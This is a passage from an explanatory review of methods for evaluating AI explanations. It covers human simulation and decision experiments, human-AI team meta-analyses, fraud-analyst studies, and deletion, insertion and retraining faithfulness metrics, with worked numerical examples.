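Language models used as judges gained far more from the explanations than the volunteers did, by about 15 points for a stronger judge and 30 for a weaker one. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the judges could apparently decline to guess, which lowers their starting score. A judge's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60 per cent of the time on yes/no questions, so a judge would be a poor substitute for the volunteers.

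Studies that use only such stand-ins disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped a second model predict them, for every model tested. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations did not help any of five predictor models. Training the explained models to give better explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The tasks may account for some of the disagreement. The positive study illustrates its method with heart-disease records, while the negative one asked models to explain mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended prompts, which is presumably harder. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found a difference between tasks. Explanations helped people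 predict news summaries but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions.

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and people may read this text as an explanation. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which parts of the reasoning affect later parts. They deleted single sentences from the reasoning of two models on simple maths problems and recorded whether a later sentence changed. Eighty people then chose which of four sentences had caused the change. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. However, in the published example, the sentence that mattered was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Deleting it changed what the model wrote next without obviously changing the arithmetic, so someone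 could choose the wrong sentence and still follow how the model reached its answer.

### Prediction compared with satisfaction and trust

People's own judgments of whether an explanation helped them are a poor guide to whether it did, though they are much easier to collect. Hase and Bansal's students rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, and these ratings did not detectably predict whether the students got the next question right. The combined explanations were among the best rated but had no clear benefit. In Baer's experiment, about 40 per cent of participants given poor heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their groups scored close to chance.

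Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared ratings, simulation and actual decisions. Their simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food, and was right 75 per cent of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

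In the simulation test, 183 people predicted the AI's judgment. They scored 64 per cent with each kind of explanation, but 62 per cent of them preferred the photographs, and they also trusted the AI more with those. In a separate experiment, 102 people made the judgment themselves, most of them with the AI's advice and explanations. Here 63 per cent preferred the ingredient lists, and people trusted the AI more with those. But they were also more likely to accept the AI's mistakes with ingredient lists. When the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 48 per cent of the time with the lists, compared with 63 per cent with photographs.

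This counts against simulation as well as ratings, since the tie at 64 per cent did not predict the 15-point difference in catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues think that simulation forces people to study explanations they would otherwise skim. Their small follow-up with 11 people fits this view. Participants made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which also demands attention, and eight preferred the photographs, as in the simulation test.

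But their simulation test was weak. Participants could see the true fat content of each plate, so anyone who ignored the explanations and gave the correct answer would have matched the AI about 75 per cent of the time. The average participant matched it less often. A balanced test like Hase and Bansal's might have revealed a difference between the two kinds of explanation, though it would still have directed participants' attention to the explanations.

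### What simulation can miss

A simulation test usually covers only a few dozen inputs. If a model fails on one input in a thousand, a random set of 32 will contain no failures about 97 per cent of the time. Including more of the model's known errors, as Hase and Bansal did, doesn't help with errors that nobody has found. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could find no real apartment that produced the mistake they needed in both versions of the model, so they invented one. They could do this because they knew the model's weights and what they meant, which is not possible with a large neural network.

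A low score doesn't prove that the explanation is false, because people may be unable to learn from a true one. Baer's team gave 51 people heatmaps that were correct by construction, along with 20 practice rounds in which they were shown the AI's answers. On the 20 test items, the group averaged 69 per cent. Twenty-three people scored 80 per cent or more, while many others stayed near chance. Across the whole experiment, 23 of the 200 participants described only the highlighting when asked what pattern the AI used, and may never have realised that they should look at the curve beneath it. The visible weights of the eight-feature price model also explained it completely and exactly, yet people found that model the hardest to predict. Rong and colleagues cite Zachary Lipton's argument that simulation makes sense only for models simple enough for a person to grasp. For other models, researchers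 can ask people something easier, such as which features the model uses.

High scores are ambiguous too. Of Baer's 23 accurate predictors, 12 correctly described the peaks and valleys that the AI used, but nine described some other pattern and two reported none. Some of these 11 may have understood the rule but been unable to put it into words. Others may have learned a different rule that happened to work on these curves and would fail on new ones. Hong and Roth found that when a follow-up question barely differed from the original, many volunteers just assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer, which was often right and didn't require the explanation.

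## Experiments in which people use explanations to make decisions

The apartment-price and nutrition experiments showed that people who can predict a model's outputs don't necessarily make better decisions with its help. The test closest to real use therefore measures the decisions themselves. People do a task with a model's help, with or without an explanation of its outputs, and the researcher counts how often they are right.

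### Which comparisons the test needs

A complete experiment measures the performance of people alone, the model alone, people with the model's output, and people with both the output and an explanation. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines two standards: human augmentation, in which people with the model do better than people alone, and human-AI synergy, in which they also do better than the model alone. The explanation's effect is the difference between the last two measurements, and neither standard isolates it.

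Some experiments don't compare people who have a model and its explanations with people who have only the model. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) criticise a study in which five anaesthetists tried to detect the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The study compared doctors who had a model and its explanations with doctors who had neither, so the improvement could have come entirely from the model's risk score.

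An invented example shows how the measurements are related. A model classifies 100 insurance claims as honest or fraudulent and gets 80 right. People working alone get 78 right. The table shows the results when people work with the model.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 14 | 8 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 84 | 84 |
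| Decisions that agree with the model (of 100) | 76 | 88 |

The explanation leads people to accept six more correct outputs and six more wrong ones, so agreement rises by 12 claims but accuracy doesn't change. Accepting a wrong output is called overreliance, and here it doubles from 6 to 12 cases out of 20. A researcher who compared the last column only with people working alone would find six more correct decisions and might credit the explanation for them.

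For yes-or-no decisions like these, the change in accuracy is a·Δr − (1 − a)·Δw, where a is the model's accuracy, Δr is the rise in the share of correct outputs that people accept, and Δw is the same rise for wrong outputs. In the example this gives 0.8 × 7.5 − 0.2 × 30 = 0 percentage points. If people behaved in the same way with other models, the explanation would raise accuracy by 3.75 points with a model that was right 90 per cent of the time and lower it by 3.75 points with one that was right 70 per cent of the time. The same explanation can therefore look helpful, useless or harmful depending on the model's accuracy on the test cases.

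### People and models of equal skill

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations when the model was more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, people with the model 75 per cent, and the model alone 87 per cent. Using the model alone would also have produced more accurate decisions in the nutrition and apartment-price experiments.

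Bansal's team therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test. The model was correct on about 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the questions. The team recruited 1,626 crowd workers and had about 100 in each condition in the end. For the reviews, they paid a bonus for scores above 90 per cent, so copying the model was not enough to earn it.

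One group saw the model's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. Some explanations covered only the model's first choice, and others covered its top two. An adaptive version covered the second choice only when the model's confidence was low.

People judging beer reviews were 82 per cent accurate alone and 89 per cent accurate when they saw the model's answer and confidence. The model alone was 84 per cent accurate. With highlights for the model's first choice, people were 88 per cent accurate, and the margin of error makes it unlikely that the highlights raised accuracy by much more than one point. In all three tasks, no type of explanation, even one written or selected by a person, was significantly better than showing just the model's answer and confidence.

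On beer reviews and logic questions, as in the insurance example, the average hid two opposite effects. Explaining the model's first choice made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, the highlights improved people's accuracy on the model's mistakes by 5 per cent. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on the model less. Explanations therefore often lead to overreliance, but not always.

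### Pooled results

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People working with a model did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the model (g = −0.23). Whether the model gave explanations made no significant difference to either result.

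Relative skill mattered much more. When people were better than the model, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the model was better, the combination did worse than the model alone (g = −0.54). One study that Vaccaro's team cites used the same design for several tasks. On bird photographs, people scored 81 per cent, the model 73 and the two together 90. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the model 73 and the two together 69. Vaccaro's team hypothesises that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the model.

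The finding about explanations is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways from those without. It also averages over good and bad explanations, so some may have helped. But Bansal's team assigned explanations at random and also found no benefit, so the usual explanations of that period probably did not improve decisions much.

Newer evidence is slightly more favourable. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI. By October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI still did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI still did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, systems that gave explanations were associated with larger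 gains over people alone (p = 0.002).

Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they report the association only for gains over people working alone. Those gains would also grow if explanations persuaded people to accept more answers from an AI that outperformed them. An explanation from a chatbot may also contain facts or arguments that help with the task, whether or not they describe how the chatbot reached its answer.

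### Professional fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) came much closer to application-grounded evaluation than the studies in which crowd workers judged beer reviews. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real purchases from an online retailer, using the risk model that the retailer already had. The purchases had medium risk scores, where the model was least certain. The analysts judged 200 from the transaction data alone, 200 with the model's score as well, and 300 with each of three kinds of explanation.

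Each explanation listed the six features of the purchase that had contributed most to the score. The explanations came from three methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter. SHAP averages each feature's effect on the score over many combinations of the other features. TreeInterpreter is a method for models made of decision trees.

Half of the purchases in the sample were fraudulent, so guessing would have given 50 per cent accuracy. The analysts' accuracy was 62 per cent with the data alone, 51 per cent with the model's score, and between 57 and 60 per cent with explanations. Explanations thus seemed to restore much of the accuracy that the analysts lost when they saw the score. However, the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant, although Amarasinghe's team later described it as significant.

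Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and retailer but made it more realistic. They kept the true fraud rate among reviewed purchases, 15 per cent, and let analysts refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They used 500 purchases per condition and added two control explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

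They replaced accuracy with percent dollar regret, which is the revenue lost through wrong decisions divided by the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its value. Blocking an honest customer's purchase costs 0.8 times its value, because the customer may pay another way and will probably come back. The team estimated these weights from the retailer's data and conversations with the analysts.

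| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Dollar regret | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Score and SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| Score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| Score and random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| Score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 s |

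None of the real explanations significantly changed accuracy or regret compared with the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Random features did about as well as real explanations. The times include a ten-minute penalty for each referral to a senior colleague, and the score saved time mostly by reducing these referrals.

The choice of metric matters because accuracy and regret can rank results differently. LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest regret, though chance could account for the differences. An analyst who approved every purchase would be right 85 per cent of the time, more often than any group in the table. But if frauds and honest purchases had the same average value, that analyst's regret would be about 13 per cent, worse than any group's.

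Amarasinghe's team says that its conclusions were drastically different from those of the first study. This is a fair description of the results for the model's score, which lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. The results for explanations differed less, since neither experiment found that they significantly improved on the score alone. The team changed the fraud rate, the metric, the available decisions and the sample size together, so we can't tell which change mattered most. The new metric can't fully explain the difference, because the pattern of accuracy results also changed. A change of users can't fully explain it either, though the analysts had more experience with explanations by the second experiment.

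The second experiment also has weaknesses. The analysts saw the SHAP explanations first and the control explanations last, so they may have become better at ignoring explanations by the end. The experiment included every analyst available for the job, but there were only three, which is too few to represent the profession.

Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe another experiment, in which participants stood in for the conference organisers who match submitted papers to reviewers. Highlights from popular explanation methods made the participants' decisions worse, although most participants thought the highlights helped. A tool designed for the task, which highlighted similar passages in the two documents being compared, improved their decisions. This tool didn't explain the model, so better decisions are not evidence that the model relied on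 the highlighted text.

### False and empty explanations

If researchers measure trust, or how often people accept a model's outputs, a false explanation can score as well as a true one. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, used misleading explanations to get domain experts to trust an untrustworthy model. They point out that an explanation can match a model's outputs closely and still hide its biases. Suppose a lender's model rejects people because of their ethnicity, in a city where ethnicity and postcode are closely linked. A rule that mentioned only postcodes would predict most of the model's decisions, and a loan officer who read it might see nothing wrong.

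Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that people trusted a nutrition app about as much with "placebic" explanations, which contain no information, as with real ones. The fraud analysts, however, were less confident with random or irrelevant features than with real explanations. With real explanations from LIME, they said they were sure of 36 per cent of their decisions, compared with 24 per cent with the score alone, but their decisions were no better.

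Researchers should measure accuracy and appropriate reliance rather than trust. Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is why the experiments with fraud analysts are more informative than a survey of the analysts' confidence would have been. But an empty explanation can still score well on accuracy alone if the model is much better than the people using it.

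*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed data from the earlier study of fake hotel reviews, in which the model was right 87 per cent of the time. Real heatmaps improved people's accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with seeing only the model's answer, and heatmaps that highlighted random words improved it by 7. People were barely better than chance on their own, so almost anything that persuaded them to accept more of the model's answers would have raised their scores. Without the random heatmaps, a researcher could have credited all 10 points to the content of the real ones.

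Measuring overreliance separately would help only if the model makes mistakes during the study. If it makes none, people's accuracy is the rate at which they accept its outputs. A study of only the 80 insurance claims that the model got right would show accuracy rising from 87.5 to 95 per cent with the explanation, but would not show that overreliance had doubled. A study of a good model can easily have this problem because a few dozen random cases may include none of the model's rare errors, as in simulation tests.

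Researchers can add known errors, as Hase and Bansal did, measure the two acceptance rates separately, and then weight them by the model's real accuracy. But this assumes that people behave the same way when errors are common, and that may not be true. Amarasinghe's team suspects that the analysts did badly in the first fraud experiment partly because they expected much less fraud than the sample contained.

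### What an ideal decision-maker could gain

When an explanation fails to improve decisions, the explanation may be poor or the task may have left little to improve. Guo and colleagues propose a way to tell these apart, which Jessica Hullman, one of the group, explains plainly in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* The researcher first defines the task as a decision problem, with the possible states of the world, the available actions and a payoff for each combination. The researcher then calculates how well an ideal decision-maker would do. This decision-maker knows how the available information relates to the true state, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

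Let R₀ be the agent's expected payoff when it knows only how common each state is, and Rₓ its expected payoff when it also sees all the features of each case. Guo and colleagues call the difference, Rₓ − R₀, the theoretic value of explanation, although it doesn't depend on any explanation. They prove that an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation z, such as a heatmap, computed from the case's features x and the model's output ŷ. The agent could compute z itself from x and ŷ, so p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ) for every state s.

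People, unlike the ideal agent, miss information in the features, and an explanation may help them notice it. Rₓ is then the highest payoff they could achieve. To see how much they could improve, the researcher collects their decisions without explanations and calculates the payoff the ideal agent would get if it saw only those decisions. The gap between that payoff and Rₓ is the potential complementary value. It makes sense to run the experiment only if this gap is large. The experiment measures the behavioural value, which is people's average payoff with the explanation minus their average without it.

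For example, suppose 60 per cent of a set of reviews are positive. An agent that always answers "positive" scores 60 per cent, and one that makes perfect use of the text scores 95. If an agent can score 93 per cent using people's unaided answers, an explanation can raise its score by at most two points. A null result would then be weak evidence about the quality of the explanation.

Guo's team found something like this in Bansal's data, where the explanations of the reviews carried almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's decisions already contained. The team therefore thinks the null result was predictable. In the hotel-review study, people's decisions contained little information about the right answer, so explanations had far more room to help.

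*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help more when they highlight information missing from people's own guesses. In a preregistered trial, 421 people priced 12 houses, first alone and then with a model. Two of the six features were disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that the model could learn from them but people could not. People's average error fell by 5.96 percentage points when they saw only the model's prediction, and by 5.88 points when they also saw a standard SHAP explanation. When the explanation also highlighted the features through which the model supplied the missing information, the error fell by 6.94 points.

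The extra highlights probably did more than attract attention. With a second model, which used only the four features people could understand, the same kind of display cut the error by 5.31 points, less than the average reduction across all displays with that model. But the benefit with the first model was only about one point, and the team had deliberately created the information gap. The trial shows that a tailored explanation can help, but not how often people at work lack information that a model has.

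The ideal decision-maker is also only as good a benchmark as the payoff the researcher specifies. A reader of Hullman's post imagined a loan officer who learns that a model rejected an applicant because being trans made the applicant's job less secure. The officer might grant the loan anyway, even if repayment was less likely. Measured by repayments, the explanation would have made the decision worse, but many people would think the officer was right to want the explanation. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the payoff leaves out something important. The officer also needs the explanation to be faithful. If the model had rejected the applicant for having a low income, the officer would have overruled it because of a false belief about its reason, and nobody could detect the mistake from the repayment record.

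## Deletion tests of faithfulness

Decision experiments can miss a false explanation, as with the loan officer. Deletion tests check an explanation against the model by removing the inputs that the explanation ranks highest.

### Removing a photograph piece by piece

For a photograph and a heatmap, the usual procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on the intact photograph and record its score for the output that the heatmap explains, such as "wolf".
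2. Rank the regions, or the single pixels, from the highest heatmap score to the lowest.
3. Cover the top-ranked region with a filler such as black, run the model again and record the new score. Do the same with the next region, keeping the earlier ones covered, until nothing is left.
4. Plot the scores against the share of the photograph removed, and compute the area under the curve.

If the heatmap ranks first what the model relied on, the score falls early and the area is small, so lower is better.

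The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the snow classifier gives a photograph of a husky on snow a score of 0.90 for "wolf", and a researcher divides the photograph into four equal regions: snow, face, body and trees. Heatmap A ranks the snow first, while heatmap B ranks it third, after the face and body.

| Regions removed | A: snow, face, body, trees | B: face, body, snow, trees |
|---|---|---|
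| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Two | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Three | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Four | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Area under the curve | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The researcher calculates the area by averaging each neighbouring pair of scores, adding up the averages and multiplying by 0.25, the share of the photograph removed at each step. For A, the area is 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.35. A gets the better score, although B is probably the more plausible heatmap.

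### From flipped digits to erased words

The test began with handwritten digits. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP, a heatmap method that passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. Nearly every pixel in their images was black or white, so they could remove one by flipping it to the opposite colour. The score for the correct digit fell quickly when they flipped the highest-ranked pixels first, and slowly when they started with pixels that LRP had scored near zero. Some of the important pixels were blank, so a heatmap that only traced the digit would have missed them. Flipping the top pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8, because the gaps on the left side of the 3 distinguish the two digits.

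Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs. They replaced small squares with random colours, up to about 16 per cent of each picture, and averaged the fall in the score:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], summed over k = 0 to L

Here f is the model's score, x₀ is the intact photograph, xₖ is the photograph after k removals and L is the total number of removals. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and higher is better. Heatmap A would get 0.52 and heatmap B 0.36. Samek and colleagues also removed squares in random order as a baseline. On one of their three collections of photographs, heatmaps that measured how sensitive the score was to tiny changes in each pixel did worse than random order. LRP, which came from largely the same group, did best.

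Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the names "deletion" and "insertion" in *RISE*. Their deletion score is the area in the table above. Their insertion score starts from a blurred copy of the picture and restores the most important pixels first, so a higher area is better. Like Jacovi and Goldberg after them, they wanted to keep human judgement out of the test. Their method, also called RISE, blacks out random parts of a picture thousands of times and scores each pixel by how well the model does when that pixel is visible. It beat three other methods on both measures, on both networks they tested.

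If regions contribute independently, as in the husky example, and both tests use the same filler, each insertion area is 1 minus the deletion area (0.65 for A and 0.45 for B), so insertion adds no new information. The two scores can rank heatmaps differently only when regions interact or the fillers differ.

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two similar measures. Their explanations are rationales, meaning words or passages selected from the input. If m(x) is the model's probability for its original answer on the text x, and r is the rationale, then:

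comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words the model relied on should lower its confidence. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because those words alone should produce nearly the same confidence as the full text. When an explanation scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues remove or keep the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and average the results.

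Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can conflict when a text is redundant. Suppose a classifier gives "a superb, wonderful film" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and either adjective alone is enough for a positive prediction. Deleting "superb" lowers the probability to 0.94, and keeping only "superb" lowers it to 0.93. As a rationale, "superb" therefore has a good sufficiency score of 0.02 but a poor comprehensiveness score of 0.01.

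On real film reviews, DeYoung's team found that LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.19, compared with 0.13 for attention (the weights the network places on words) and 0.06 for random scores. But attention agreed better than LIME with the words people had marked as evidence, so the more plausible explanation was less faithful by this measure.

### Strange inputs and retraining

A photograph with black squares is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture is strange and not because the missing part mattered. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. A standard network classified 76.7 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels with an average colour cut the network's accuracy to 0.5 per cent. Yet a new network trained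 on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the useful information had survived but the original network couldn't use it.

They therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The researcher removes the pixels that the heatmaps rank highest from every training and test photograph, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. A good heatmap method should make accuracy fall further than removing random pixels does. Three common methods did worse than random removal, although all three had seemed to work without retraining. Two methods that combine the heatmaps of 15 noisy copies of a photograph did much better.

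An artificial dataset gives clearer support for retraining, because Hooker's team knew that only four of its 16 features carried information. They deliberately ranked these four last. Removing features in that order without retraining still lowered accuracy quickly, as if the ranking were good. When the model was retrained, accuracy held until three-quarters of the features were gone.

The drawback is that the retrained network is a different model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. If accuracy holds, however, the removed pixels may still have mattered to the original model. For example, if a researcher removes the snow from every training photograph used for the snow classifier, the new classifier may learn to recognise the animals' faces. Its accuracy then holds up, so a heatmap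 that correctly shows the original classifier's reliance on snow gets a bad score. Hooker's team recognises that redundant information can keep accuracy high after informative pixels are removed, and recommends testing many levels of removal. Accuracy would then drop sharply once the faces were removed as well, but this would not show which of the two clues the original classifier had used. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise describes ROAR as more of a test of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

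Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a heatmap can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the model. Their example amounts to two coins, where the correct label is always the result of the first coin. Some models rely on the first coin and others on the second. A faithful explanation gives the highest rank to the coin the model uses, so for models that rely on the second coin, ROAR removes that coin and leaves the first, which still gives the label. An explanation that ranks the first coin highest whatever the model removes the label every time and gets the better score.

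The same team then blurred real heatmaps without using any information from the models. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on a variant called ROAD. Blurring might help by reducing noise in the pixel rankings, but ROAR must also partly reward the shape of the removed area, because shape affected accuracy even when pixels were removed at random, without any information about the model. With half of each bird photograph removed, accuracy after retraining was 71 per cent when the missing pixels were scattered and 28 per cent when they formed a single rectangle.

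### What to put in the hole

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) avoids visible artefacts by inpainting each hole left by deletion, which extends the surrounding picture into the gap. But a small hole in a snowfield would be filled with more snow, so the score for "wolf" would barely change.

Every filler has this kind of problem. Bach and colleagues warned that a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur. Petsiuk and colleagues chose black for deletion because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They chose blur for insertion because an oval region restored on a plain background might look like a balloon. For the snow classifier, which also responds to light backgrounds, white filler would leave much of the evidence for "wolf" in place, so the same heatmap could score well with black filler and badly with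 white.

The choice of filler probably favours some methods. RISE darkens parts of the picture to black when it builds a heatmap, and the deletion test blacks out pixels to grade it, so the two measure very similar things. This is fair if the heatmap is meant only to show what happens when parts of the picture turn black, but not if it is meant to show what the model relies on in general. The shared filler can't fully explain RISE's lead, because RISE also did best on the insertion test, which used blur.

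Results can also depend on how much of the picture the researcher removes. In the inpainting experiment, a method called Integrated Gradients made the score fall fastest at first, but the fall then stalled, so the method would look better in a test that removed less of the picture. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most studies remove every pixel, but some stop at 3.6, 30 or 50 per cent.

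### Scores that depend on the model

Even a perfect explanation gets different scores on different models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two models, each a weighted sum of four on-off features. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model, and 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. With every feature on, both models output 1, and the weights are the exact explanation. The average fall in output, where higher is better, is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second score is higher only because that model relies mostly on one feature.

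The best possible score also depends on how features interact. In another comparison, one model responds if either feature in a pair is on, and the other responds only if both are. The best possible score is 0.60 for the first model, because removing one feature of a pair doesn't change its output, and 0.925 for the second.

Real language classifiers differ by similar amounts. On one dataset, the highest achievable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared models by their raw scores.

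Their remedy is to rescale each score between the worst and best possible for that model and input:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

For the husky, the best order gives an area of 0.35 and the worst, with the snow last, gives 0.65. On a scale where the worst order scores 0 and the best scores 1, heatmap A gets 1 and heatmap B gets (0.65 − 0.55) / (0.65 − 0.35), or one-third. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, about 479 million for a 12-word sentence. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use an approximate search that keeps only the most promising partial orders.

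Rescaling never changes which of two heatmaps scores better on a single photograph, though it can change averages over many photographs. It also doesn't solve the problem that the damaged inputs look strange, since the best possible deletion order is best only for the filler chosen to replace the deleted pixels.

### Better scores without better explanations

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly raised models' comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing any prediction or explanation on ordinary test texts. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. They exploited the fact that a text with its key words missing, or one made only of those words, looks different from normal text, so a model can treat it differently.

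A crude version for photographs would add a detector for black squares to the snow classifier and output zero for "wolf" whenever it finds one. The scores would then be 0.90, 0, 0, 0 and 0 for every heatmap. Heatmaps A and B would both get an area of about 0.11, better than the 0.35 that A got with the original classifier, although the classifier's behaviour on real photographs would be unchanged.

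This trick changes the model, so it doesn't help a researcher who compares heatmap methods on a model that someone else built. It matters when a developer advertises a model as easier to explain, or trains it to get good scores. *Explanation-based Training* openly uses deletion and insertion as training targets. The scores alone don't show whether such a model has come to depend on fewer pixels or has only learned how to respond to blanked-out images.

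### Heatmaps of a scrambled network

A heatmap can also fail a more basic test, which is whether it depends on the model at all. Hooker and colleagues describe the sanity checks that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. One check replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers and measures how much the heatmap changes. Another randomises the labels in the dataset. Random parameters erase everything the network had learned about wolves, so the heatmap should change. If it still highlights the same places, it reflects the photograph rather than the network.

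Visually convincing heatmaps can fail this check. An edge filter, a fixed formula that marks sharp changes in brightness, doesn't use the network at all, so its output would be identical after scrambling. Yet it would outline the husky neatly and could easily pass for an explanation. Hooker's team used such a filter as a control in its ROAR experiments, and the three common heatmap methods did no better.

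The randomisation check needs no filler or damaged photographs, so it avoids the main objections to deletion. But it can only rule heatmaps out. A method that turned the network's parameters into meaningless speckles would pass, because new parameters would produce new speckles.

### Whether the metrics agree

Deletion and insertion can rank methods in nearly opposite orders. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports these averages for photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection.

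| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| XRAI | 0.40 | 0.086 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.051 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.033 |
| LRP | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.029 |

The top three methods on insertion are the bottom three on deletion. Scores varied a lot between photographs, so the small gaps between methods mean little, but the overall pattern probably arises because RISE, XRAI and LIME highlight broad patches, while LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients score individual pixels. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that one method's insertion score improved when its heatmaps were more spread out, and its deletion score improved when they were sharper. It recommends deletion, which at least starts from the real photograph. However, broad patches seem to score better on ROAR,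 so switching from deletion to ROAR could reverse the bias instead of removing it.

The text measures can also conflict. On one of DeYoung's datasets, attention did slightly better than random scores on comprehensiveness (0.11 against 0.08, where higher is better) but worse on sufficiency (0.58 against 0.49, where lower is better).

Recent work has not resolved these conflicts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a finding by Tomsett and colleagues that popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly, and recommends using several and reporting where they disagree. Explanations written as sentences need other metrics, but these also conflict. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two of them to four language models' explanations of their answers to commonsense questions. On average, 48 per cent of the explanations passed one metric and failed the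 other. In about two-thirds of these cases the explanation passed the same metric, so the disagreement is partly a difference in strictness.

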